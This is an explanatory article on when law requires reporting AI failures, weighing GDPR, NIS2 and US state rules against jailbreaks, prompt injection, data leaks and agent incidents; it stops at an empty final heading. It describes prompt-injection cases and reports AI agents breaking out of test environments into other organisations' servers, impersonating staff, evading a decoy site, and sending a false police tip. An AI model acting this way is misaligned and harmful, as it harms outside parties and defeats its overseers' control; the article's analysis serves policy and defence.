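# When a jailbreak or AI model failure must be reported by law

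## AI failures and the parts of a reporting duty

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell someone, usually a public authority, that something has gone wrong. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have long had such duties, and many organisations that hold personal data or run important networks now have them too. Whether the organisation behind an AI system must report a failure depends on the country, the kind of failure and often on whether anybody got hurt.

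Three kinds of law might require a report. Data-breach laws protect personal information. The best known, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows 72 hours to notify the authority. Cyber-incident laws protect networks and services; the EU's NIS2 directive requires an early warning within 24 hours. The newest kind covers AI itself. California's law on frontier models (the most capable ones) generally gives their developers 15 days to report. In July 2025, Wei and Heim (2025) found only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

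### Five kinds of failure

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. The user is the one who defeats the safeguard, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) emphasizes this in its glossary entry.

In a prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. Someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text that leads a recruiter's screening tool to approve the applicant for interview. NIST and the law firm Heuking, in *When AI Is Hijacked* (2026), also use the term "direct" prompt injection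 for cases where the user types the offending instruction. Below, "prompt injection" means only the hidden kind, and a user's own attempt to get past a refusal is called a jailbreak.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. If that is right, reporting law has to treat these events as recurring, and organisations that connect a model to their email will repeatedly have to decide whether they must report an incident.

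Data leakage means that personal or confidential data reach someone not entitled to them through an AI system. There are four routes:

- Inputs: an employee types a patient's history into an outside service that has no right to hold it.
- Connected tools: an assistant with access to the personnel database shows one employee another's salary.
- Stored conversations: a badly secured log lets outsiders read what customers told a chatbot.
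- Memorised training data: a model reproduces a private person's telephone number from the text on which its developer trained it.

The law-firm note *AI in Business Operations* attributes much of the practical risk to the permissions around a model and less to the model itself. It also warns that companies underestimate chat histories, which collect questions, context and internal documents in one place. A company that investigates only the model after a leak may therefore miss the source.

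Harmful output is an answer, image or decision from an AI system that hurts someone even though nobody broke into the system and no data leaked. Examples include chatbot replies that encourage a user's delusions until the user comes to harm, and invented facts that harm someone who relies on them.

The remaining kind is uninstructed action by an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as browsing, running code or sending messages. Wei and Heim mention a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the most careful definition. (The guidance uses "super intelligence"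 to mean AI, including today's systems.) It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by one or more agents that compromises the operator's limits on the task or the arrangements for human oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the company.

In this guidance, an agent that obeys a prompt injection is not acting "uninstructed", because it has followed an instruction, even though an attacker gave it. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore do not treat the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. For example, if hidden text in a false invoice directs an agent to pay it, an attacker instructed the payment. If the agent pays the invoice without direction from anyone and overrides a spending limit to do so, the payment may count as a control incident. An investigator may need the agent's full logs to tell which happened.

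Agents also give attackers more places to start. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which collects the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents that involve agents, lists known vulnerabilities in the data an agent reads, the context it carries and the tools it can use. The paper finds that an agent differs only slightly from any other AI system under the definitions of the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), but that the difference is substantial for reporting.

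These five categories overlap because some name causes and others name effects. A prompt injection can produce a data leak, and a jailbreak can produce a harmful output or nothing of consequence. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose a simpler division into attacks on the AI system and harm from its misuse or malfunction. They classify prompt injection as an attack, and hallucinations and help with crime as misuse or malfunction. Jailbreaks fit neither category neatly, because the user attacks a safeguard but the damage, if any, comes from what the user does with the answer. NIST's glossary lists this as "misuse enablement", separate from compromised privacy, integrity and availability, the traditional concerns of computer security. Laws written around those concerns may not clearly cover misuse enablement.

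### Six questions to ask of any reporting duty

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, from aviation to pesticides, and arrived at seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. Their interest is in designing such systems, voluntary ones included, and they set aside security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. For someone who wants to know whether an existing law applies to an event, some of their dimensions matter less (whether the reporter can stay anonymous, for example), and time, which has no dimension of its own in their scheme, matters a great deal. With those changes, six questions remain:

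1. What kind of event triggers the duty?
2. How grave must the event be?
3. Who must report?
4. When does the clock start, and how long does it run?
5. Who receives the report?
6. What follows, both from reporting and from failing to report?

Whether an event triggers a reporting duty depends on the law's exact wording. The US federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, as well as violations of security policies and acceptable use policies. Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an attack on AI leaves out the policy violations. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot has very likely broken the provider's acceptable use policy, so the federal definition covers the event more easily. Neither definition creates a reporting duty by itself, but a statute that adopted one would cover the same events.

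Wei and Heim grade the gravity of an event by how far a risk has turned into harm. If a model sometimes gets drug doses wrong, that flaw is a hazard. Releasing the model to the public exposes the outside world to the flaw, which creates what they call a situation. If a user receives a wrong dose and a pharmacist catches it, that is a near miss; if the user takes the dose and falls ill, it is a harm event. They count only near misses and harm events as incidents. A law can set its reporting threshold at any of these stages, and can add a test of how bad the harm was or how likely it is to follow.

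Even the phrase "near miss" has more than one meaning. Wei and Heim use it for an event that stopped short of harm. NIST, NSA and CISA use it for an event that stopped short of a control incident, which does not require harm to anyone. If an agent switches off its own monitoring for an afternoon inside a laboratory and causes no harm, the event is at most a near miss under the first definition but could be a full incident under the second. Two companies could therefore both honestly tell a regulator that they had no incidents last year and mean quite different things.

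Four legal roles are relevant to who must report, two from AI law and two from data protection law. In AI law, the developer (EU law says "provider") is the organisation that builds a model or AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or service. In data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

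A company can hold one role from each pair at once. For example, a travel agency might run its customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from an AI company. The agency is the deployer, and it is also the controller because it decides what to do with its customers' details. The AI company is the developer, and it is a processor while it stores the conversations on the agency's instructions. If it uses them to train its next model for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use. A single leak from the chatbot could therefore put duties on both companies, under different laws and with different deadlines.

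The organisation that must report may also lack the facts. The agency hears the customer's complaint, the AI company has the technical logs, and possibly neither knows what the customer did with the chatbot's answer. Wei and Heim say more generally that knowledge of AI incidents is probably scattered along the supply chain. Data protection law partly addresses this problem by requiring a processor that discovers a breach to tell the controller without undue delay.

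To meet a reporting deadline, an organisation needs to know what starts the clock. Suppose a prompt injection makes an assistant send out a file on Monday morning. The IT department notices an odd outgoing message on Thursday afternoon and confirms the following Tuesday that the file held customer data. If a 72-hour clock starts with the event, it expires before the IT department notices the message. If it starts with suspicion, it expires on Sunday. If it starts with confirmation, the company has until Friday of the second week, and it has a reason to investigate slowly.

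The report can go to more than one recipient. The federal guidance on control incidents recommends three separate practices: dealing with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. The GDPR likewise separates notice to the authority from notice to the people whose data are involved, and sets a higher risk threshold for the second. A regulator can use a technical account of what failed, but a customer mostly needs to know whether to change a password or watch a bank account.

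A report can lead to an audit, a penalty, a public notice or a warning to other companies. Wei and Heim distinguish between two purposes of these consequences, learning from failures and holding someone accountable for them. Few systems pursue both, because the two purposes require opposite designs. A company that expects a fine has less reason to volunteer an embarrassing mistake. A legal duty to report partly solves this problem, but only if companies face worse consequences for staying silent than for reporting, and if someone could discover the failures they don't report.

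### Five test cases

Definitions of this sort are hard to compare in the abstract. Each law discussed below will therefore be tried on the same five invented events:

1. A user jailbreaks a public chatbot into giving instructions that its developer trained it to refuse. Nothing more happens.
2. A prompt injection in an incoming email makes a company's AI assistant send a customer file to a stranger.
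3. An employee pastes client records into a public chatbot.
4. A chatbot gives a user advice that leads to serious injury.
5. An agent under test enters another organisation's server but reads no personal data.

The country, sector and size of the organisation are deliberately left out of the facts because those details determine how several laws apply.

In the jailbreak case, a safeguard has failed completely but nobody is worse off, which makes it hard to judge how serious the failure is. In the injury case, the harm is severe even though the system's security may have been perfect throughout. A law triggered by a security breach will therefore treat these two cases very differently from a law triggered by harm.

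The email case looks the most like a conventional data breach, with an attacker, a victim and a missing file, except that the attacker never had to log in to anything. Heuking describes almost the same scenario, in which an assistant that summarises internal documents forwards them to outsiders, as a realistic risk for companies that use agents. When client records go into a public chatbot, there is no attacker. An employee chose to share the data, perhaps to save an hour's work, and the recipient is a company with its own terms of service. Perhaps no one in the client's firm will think of this as an incident or mention it to the person who handles notifications.

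The invented agent case closely resembles real events. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, had escaped an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the incident closest to the invented case, the model stopped after concluding that its target was real. The invented agent is assumed to read no personal data, which keeps the focus on the intrusion.

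Whether such an agent acted "uninstructed" is debatable. Anthropic's testers had told their models to break into a machine, and had wrongly told them that they had no internet access. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to behave as intended. On that view, the agent did roughly what its testers asked, but on a server they never meant it to enter, and the organisation that owned the server would see an intrusion either way.

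## Three views of what the law should require

People who agree on the facts of an intrusion like that may still disagree about whether the law should have required anyone to report it. Some think existing breach and cyber law already covers the cases that matter. Others want a separate AI reporting duty that applies before anyone gets hurt. A third group, which prominently includes the largest AI companies, expects developers and governments to learn more from confidential sharing than from compulsory reports.

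### Existing law is enough

The Australian Government (2026) set out this view in March, in its response to a Senate inquiry into AI. It said that established laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workplace safety and discrimination, would "remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". It also set aside A$29.8 million over four years for an AI Safety Institute that would test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators but would not itself be a regulator. The government was writing about AI in general, and it changed course later in the year, after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal. Applied to reporting, the March position means that a company reports an AI failure when the failure does something an existing law already covers.

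The argument for this is that a customer whose file has gone to a stranger needs the same warning whether a clerk mistyped an address, a burglar took a laptop or an attacker used an email to plant instructions in an AI assistant. The privacy regulator also needs much the same facts in each case. A statute whose only test is whether someone obtained personal information without a right to it can cover all three, and legislators don't have to amend it for each new technology.

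A law written for AI has to make distinctions that a breach law can ignore. Under the US federal guidance of October 2026, for example, it matters whether hidden instructions led an agent to pay a false invoice. If an AI assistant sends a file outside the company, a breach law lets the company report the disclosure first and work out the cause later.

Where an existing law has a gap, people who hold this view would amend that law. The Australian response gives the example of the government's August 2024 amendment to the Criminal Code, which made clear that the offences of sharing sexual material without consent cover material created or altered with AI. The response also cites the country's medicines regulator, which already oversees AI in medical device software. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice could come under that regulator if the law treats it as a device, and the regulator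 has the expertise to recognise a dangerous dose.

Existing regulators also have staff, forms, precedents and the power to fine, while a new AI authority starts with very little. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises a similar worry about a proposal for the US government to test models before release. Developers could release a model if the testers missed a deadline, so the requirement would be only as effective as the agency's staff and tools allowed. A reporting duty would have the same weakness if nobody had time to read the reports.

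A new reporting requirement could also duplicate existing ones. A European company whose AI assistant has leaked customer data and disrupted a service may already have to file separate reports under NIS2 and the GDPR. If an AI law adds a third, the few people trying to contain the incident must describe it again, in different terms, to an office that may know less about the company than the other two. *AI Incident Reporting*, an earlier review of national rules on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a draft measure with which the Cyberspace Administration of China wanted to merge scattered requirements to report cyber incidents. Companies would have reported the harmful results of frontier models within the same framework.

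The causes of this year's incidents also lend the view some support. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented, and not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them. If that is right, enforcing those standards might do more good than adding a reporting requirement. But Thallam also thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime, so one can accept this diagnosis and still support changing the law.

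This view is hard to defend when an agent enters another organisation's server but reads no personal data. Privacy law doesn't apply. Cyber law may require the server's owner to report, but the owner sees only the intrusion, while the company that ran the agent knows why it happened and how easily it could happen again. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find no US federal law that clearly requires developers to report such breakouts, and note that most known ones exposed no personal data. The main federal computer-crime statute is little help, because prosecutors must prove that someone intended the unauthorised access.

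A legislature could close that gap without an AI law by amending cyber law so that whoever causes an intrusion must report it, whether or not AI was involved. It would then have to decide whether an agent's escape inside its own developer's network counts as an intrusion, and that decision would put a rule about AI into a supposedly neutral law.

### AI needs its own duty

Arnold and Llerena (2026) make the most developed case for a separate duty in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They wrote it for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to tell anyone.

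They argue first that AI developers understand their models far better than governments do and may be reluctant to disclose serious failures. In a more settled industry that gap would matter less, because inspectors would know what good practice looks like and which questions to ask. But frontier AI has no agreed best practice, and politicians disagree about how dangerous it is. Evidence from real incidents is one of the few things that could resolve those disagreements.

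A reporting law can supply that evidence only if it requires reports early enough. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require a report only after physical harm. Without harm, they can still require one if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but a company can hardly know on the first day of an incident whether that has happened. It may take weeks of reading logs to establish whether an agent hid its actions or just used every means it had. Arnold and Llerena object that such a law makes reporting depend on the same information that the report should produce. The harm thresholds are flawed for a different reason, because governments would hear about a disaster with dozens of deaths anyway.

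They would require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. The events they suggest are unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. The theft of a model or a loss of control would count even if it hurt nobody. Under this test, a developer would almost certainly have to report the agent in another organisation's server. It might also have to report the jailbreak, if the user got instructions that testers had believed the model could not give.

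"Likely to change beliefs about risk" is a vaguer standard than a set number of injuries, and a company's lawyers could argue in good faith that almost nothing meets it. Arnold and Llerena would deal with this by giving an agency the power to write and revise detailed rules. An event that is surprising in 2026 may be routine by 2028, and the agency could then take it off the list of reportable events.

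They also try to limit the burden of reporting. Lawmakers could require only a short report under a broad trigger and save more demanding disclosures for narrow triggers. In an emergency, the developer could send a bare notice first and a full account once it has dealt with the problem. Companies could cover less urgent events in periodic reports, in some cases combined and anonymised.

Arnold and Llerena want reports to contain more than the existing state laws require, which is little beyond a date and a brief summary. A regulator could not judge from that how worried to be. For the Hugging Face intrusion, they want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what the testers had asked the models to do, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether there had been earlier warnings, and what would change before testing resumed. They would also give authorities investigative powers, because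 nobody writing a form can anticipate every question.

Their other main demand is that the duty should cover models the public cannot use. Developers test their most capable systems internally first, sometimes with safeguards turned off. Earlier advocates paid less attention to internal testing. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argued for compulsory reporting on national-security grounds and grouped frontier AI development with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, but its proposed regime was for incidents after deployment. The intrusion that made the subject urgent happened sixteen months later, during an internal test.

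A broader argument for mandatory reporting concerns timing. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that regulates early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. A duty to report is a comparatively modest way to address this dilemma, since it doesn't restrict what developers may build and it provides evidence for whoever writes the next law. This argument could persuade someone who opposes most other regulation of AI.

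In September 2026 GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, published Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which makes seven recommendations based on the general case. Some of the reasons below come from Kara's brief, and others from the events and commentary around it.

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses. Officials in California said that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the state's threshold, yet even limited investigations of it produced concrete lessons.
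2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Agents have broken out of test environments and into other companies, so a duty that begins at release would start too late.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The investigations so far were voluntary and narrow, and they left important questions open. EU law does not require an outside investigation either.
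4. Make it easier to trace an agent to the organisation running it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and the public learned only on 21 July that the agents were OpenAI's. A victim that can't identify the operator can't ask it to stop.
5. Specify the data that developers must preserve. As LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out, the state laws compel a report but do not specify what evidence the developer must keep or what investigation must follow.
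6. Pilot safe harbours, meaning legal protection for those who report early and candidly. A company that expects punishment for its candour will write a late and uninformative report.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and pass the lessons to the rest of the industry. Otherwise a second developer can repeat a failure that a regulator already has on file.

Only the first two recommendations would expand what must be reported. The rest concern other parts of the reporting process, and a government could adopt most of them without changing what must be reported.

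### Voluntary sharing teaches more

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, accepts compulsory reporting for clearly defined serious incidents but argues that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses, anomalies and early warnings. Most of the learning in any safety system comes from events short of disaster, so this approach would leave much of it to voluntary reporting.

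The Forum's case depends on distinguishing sharing from reporting. Companies share information continually and in both directions, often before anything has gone wrong, whereas they report in one direction, after a defined event, because a law requires it. If a jailbreak leads to nothing further, the developer that discovers it could tell its competitors the same day, and they could try it on their own models that evening. A notice to a state office might not reach the competitors' engineers for months, if at all.

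In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, threats from people trying to manipulate models or access them without authorisation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Jailbreaks are the first example listed under vulnerabilities. Recipients may use the information only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, detecting threats, testing models or preparing for incidents. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which matters because six large rivals are exchanging confidential information.

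This depends on trust, and the Forum says that the value of sharing falls quickly once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. Suppose an engineer warned in March that an email assistant followed instructions hidden in messages, a manager put off the repair until June, and a customer file leaked in May. Another company would learn a lot from that sequence of dates, but the customer's lawyer could use it in a lawsuit. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) makes the general point that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure.

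US politics made this fear more reasonable in 2026. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. If a government relies on lawsuits to discipline developers and also asks them to describe their mistakes in full, their lawyers have a strong reason to edit the descriptions.

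The Forum's other main concern is over-reporting. If a law defines incidents too broadly, regulators receive so many reports that they struggle to find the serious ones, and if the definition is vague, each company interprets it differently and nobody can compare the results. Counting every successful jailbreak of a popular chatbot as an incident would soon cause both problems. The Forum also warns that if a deadline forces a company to explain the root cause before it has finished investigating, the explanation will turn out to be wrong.

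It also warns that a badly designed mandate can discourage voluntary reporting. If telling the Forum about a weakness starts a legal deadline, a careful company will tell the Forum less. Lawmakers who want both systems would therefore have to ensure that voluntary reports don't automatically trigger legal duties.

Voluntary reporting also has support outside industry. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation backed a government-run hub that would take voluntary reports of serious risks and harms, including cyber threats and illegal discrimination. The group expected the government to analyse the reports and set standards where they showed a need. Unlike the Forum's pilot, the hub would give the information to a public agency and not only to the companies' competitors.

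Voluntary disclosure has also worked well in one case. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October test in which Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break in and impersonated Epoch's staff by name. Trajectory moved them to a local copy of the site, but they twice worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one.

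Trajectory and Epoch published accounts on the same day, though no regulator had asked for either. Trajectory described its own lapses, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers should get consent beforehand, monitor tests while they run and report fully afterwards. A statutory form would probably not have drawn out the detail about the manager.

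Neely concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. Neely attributes their candour to each knowing that the other would publish. That supports public disclosure more than a confidential exchange, where outsiders never see the account. It also applies only when the other party has noticed the incident and is willing to talk about it.

The Forum calls its first year promising and says that sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't name any of them or say how often members shared anything. Some confidentiality is unavoidable, since publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers, but the Forum could publish counts and dates without the methods. Until it does, outsiders have to take the main claim for this view largely on trust.

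### Safe harbours and late disclosures

Advocates of compulsory reporting reply that the law should stop penalising candour, and that companies given the choice have often disclosed late.

The idea of a safe harbour predates this year's incidents. The 2024 paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting framework. For voluntary schemes, it also proposed a kind of bond, which developers would pay when they joined and get back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. A company that withheld reports would then lose the money not yet returned, even if no statute required it to report.

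A legislator drafting a safe harbour has to decide what it covers. The narrowest version stops a plaintiff or prosecutor from using the report itself as evidence, but lets them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. A wider version stops regulators from punishing a company for an incident that it reported promptly. The widest protects the company from liability for the incident itself, so someone injured by its chatbot might lose a claim because the company had reported the incident. The 2024 proposal protects participation in reporting but does not protect the company from liability for the incident.

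The Institute for Security and Technology explains that under the widest version, a developer could erase its liability by reporting an incident, so it would have less reason to prevent one. In the framework the institute examined, developers would be liable for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, and that liability would make the other obligations effective. The objection hardly applies to a rule that only prevents the report from being used in court.

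Within a few weeks, the White House tried both threatening AI developers and protecting them from liability. In October 2026 its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By mid-November the task force was urging federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily reported critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. Officials at a meeting reportedly said the earlier standards for taking action could discourage companies from sharing information.

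This is a recommendation to agencies, and each would have to carry it out. It also leaves much of the lawsuit problem unsolved, because a federal agency can promise to hold back its own enforcement but can't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Only legislation could firmly protect a company from their lawsuits. For now, a developer's lawyer would probably still advise caution.

The stronger reply is that companies have disclosed incidents late. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google said nothing publicly for almost two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal, and then wrote only to a general enquiries mailbox. OpenAI later apologised to Australia and said it should have shared preliminary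 findings before finishing its internal investigation. Doing so would have been close to the staged report Arnold and Llerena recommend, and a statute could have required it.

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion and allowed an outside investigation, and Anthropic searched its old test records and published what it found. But the companies chose the timing, the contents and the recipients. In late 2025, before the first of the new state laws took effect, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, searched public material for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at five large US developers. It found no information about one at any of them. OpenAI did describe internal plans for handling incidents, but such plans may not cover telling anyone outside the company.

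Legal protection and a legal duty also work better together. A company that is protected but has no duty to report can still decide it is better off staying silent, while a duty without protection can be met by sending a date and two carefully worded sentences. This is presumably why Kara's list includes both a safe harbour and compulsory reporting, a combination that many of the Forum's members could perhaps accept if the definitions were narrow enough.

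### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four points, and a person need not take the same side on all of them.

**Is manipulating a model a breach?** Someone who thinks existing law is enough needs manipulation to count as a breach at least in the email case, where an attacker obtains a file without ever logging in. If a regulator decided that nobody had broken any security because the assistant was allowed to read the file and send messages, that view would lose one of its best examples. The jailbreak is harder to call a breach, because the user was entitled to use the chatbot and took nobody's data. Arnold and Llerena can avoid the question by asking whether a safeguard failed in an informative way, and the Forum can do so by treating the jailbreak as a weakness to share.

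**Should the law require reports of near misses?** All three camps can accept compulsory reports of catastrophes, but they disagree about near misses. Hoefer thinks a collection of near misses could show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming test results rarely lead to real problems. The Forum doubts that a mandate is the right way to collect them. In December 2025, an advocate of a federal database proposed a compromise in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, while reports of near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. That division is easy to administer, but it would have let OpenAI decide whether to report the Hugging Face intrusion, an outcome Kara and LawAI want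 to prevent.

A duty to report helps little if nobody detects the event. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company did not detect it until late September. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, observe that after OpenAI's disclosure other developers quickly found similar, previously undisclosed incidents of their own. They also doubt that a duty on frontier developers reaches far enough. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models anyone can download could power a worm (a program that spreads itself from one device to the next) that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a downloadable model may have no logs of what happens on other people's computers. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, proposed in 2024 that the public should be able to report incidents alongside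 the companies. An injured chatbot user, or the owner of a server that an agent has entered, may well know something is wrong before the developer does.

**Do reports make anyone safer?** Every side has the least evidence on this question. Wei and Heim list plausible uses for reports, including preventing repeat incidents, discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers set prices. Each requires someone to read the reports and act on them. The Forum warns that requiring reports does not create the capacity to respond to them, and Arnold and Llerena agree that reporting to a state agency with little authority would bring most of the burden and little of the benefit. They complain that some state laws restrict what the state may pass on from developers' assessments of their own internal use of AI, so a state office in Illinois might be unable to share a discovery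 that mattered to national security.

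## GDPR's 72-hour rule applied to prompt injection and leaked data

A European company that loses a customer file to a prompt injection will usually look first at the GDPR, because it covers almost every organisation that handles personal data and its deadline is short. The GDPR's breach rules don't mention AI. Whether they cover a manipulated model depends on the definition of a personal data breach in Article 4(12). It requires a "breach of security" that results in someone seeing or obtaining personal data without authorisation, or in the data's loss, alteration or destruction, whether unlawful or accidental.

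### Is a manipulated model a "breach of security"?

The definition requires a breach of security that leads to a result such as unauthorised disclosure of personal data. In the email case, the disclosure is clear because a stranger has the customer file. The breach of security is harder to establish because the assistant had permission to read the file and send email. The company's lawyer could argue that following a bad instruction was a software error, like writing a bad summary, and not a breach of security.

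Regulators' examples make that argument hard to defend. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published a short guide for organisations called *Personal data breaches* (2025). It describes an insurance agent who could see information on two dozen customers he was not responsible for because an Excel file had faulty settings. The EDPB treats this as a breach, although there was no attacker and the agent reported the mistake himself. The UK kept the same definition after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, counts sending personal data to the wrong recipient as a breach in its own guide, also called *Personal data breaches*. A clerk who mistypes an address has permission to open the file and send email, just as the assistant did. If the clerk's mistake is a breach of security, it is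 hard to see why the assistant's message would not be one too.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires security against unauthorised or unlawful processing and against accidental loss, whatever the technical route. The law-firm note *AI in Business Operations* applies this to AI, warning that a manipulated prompt or an assistant with too many permissions can "quickly escalate into a data protection incident". This is the firm's interpretation, and no EU court appears to have ruled on a prompt injection.

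Helbing, a German IT lawyer, stresses in the guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* that the definition concerns data security and not every infringement of data protection law. Processing data without a legal basis is unlawful but isn't by itself a breach. For example, if a company deliberately connects its assistant to a vendor that has no right to the data, the transfer is unlawful, but Article 33, which governs notification, doesn't apply. Article 33 does apply if hidden text in an email makes the assistant send the same data to the same vendor.

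Calling an incident a "breach" is not a legal admission of fault, though companies may resist the word because it sounds like one. According to the EDPB's guide, a breach is not necessarily an infringement, and authorities need not use their corrective powers. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, that a disclosure to outsiders does not by itself prove inadequate security. This matters especially for prompt injection because, if David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is right that there may never be a complete defence against it, a company could take every reasonable precaution and still have a breach to report.

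A breach can occur even if no data leave the company. The EDPB distinguishes breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so an agent that overwrites or deletes customer records can cause one. In one EDPB example, an attacker encrypted a hospital's data but did not copy them. The hospital could restore the data from a backup within days, but it had to cancel or postpone operations, and the EDPB says it should notify both the data protection authority and the patients. An agent that wiped the same system by mistake would have the same effect on the patients, and the GDPR's definition of a breach covers accidental destruction.

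### What the company must report, and to whom

A company that finds a breach has to assess the risk to the people whose data are involved. Article 33 requires it to notify the authority unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to their rights and freedoms. This wording puts the burden on the company, so it has to notify if it is unsure. Helbing also advises companies to notify when unsure, and adds that they can correct an unnecessary notification without facing a sanction.

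The relevant risks include identity theft, fraud, discrimination, a damaged reputation and mere loss of control over one's data. The company weighs how severe the consequences could be and how likely they are. In the insurance example, the EDPB concludes that the authority does not have to be notified, because the file covered few customers and contained nothing sensitive, and the agent, who was under a duty of secrecy, confirmed in writing that he had deleted it. A company has no such assurance when someone obtains a file by planting instructions in an email.

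Article 34 sets a higher threshold for telling the people affected. The company must inform them without undue delay if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. The ICO gives the accidental disclosure of patient records as a typical case. Some exceptions apply, for instance where encryption makes the data unreadable. If the company decides not to tell people, the authority can order it to.

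The company must record even a breach below both thresholds in an internal register, which the authority can inspect. The entry covers the facts of the breach, its effects and what the company did about it. The company may also need to reassess a breach later. In an EDPB example, a burglar steals an encrypted USB key. The company may not have to report the theft if it has a backup and the encryption holds, but it must notify if someone later compromises the decryption key.

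A company that fails to notify risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Inadequate security is a separate infringement, and an authority can penalise both. Helbing warns that the authority may also treat a missing notification as a sign of poor security. Individuals can also claim damages.

### The email case, hour by hour

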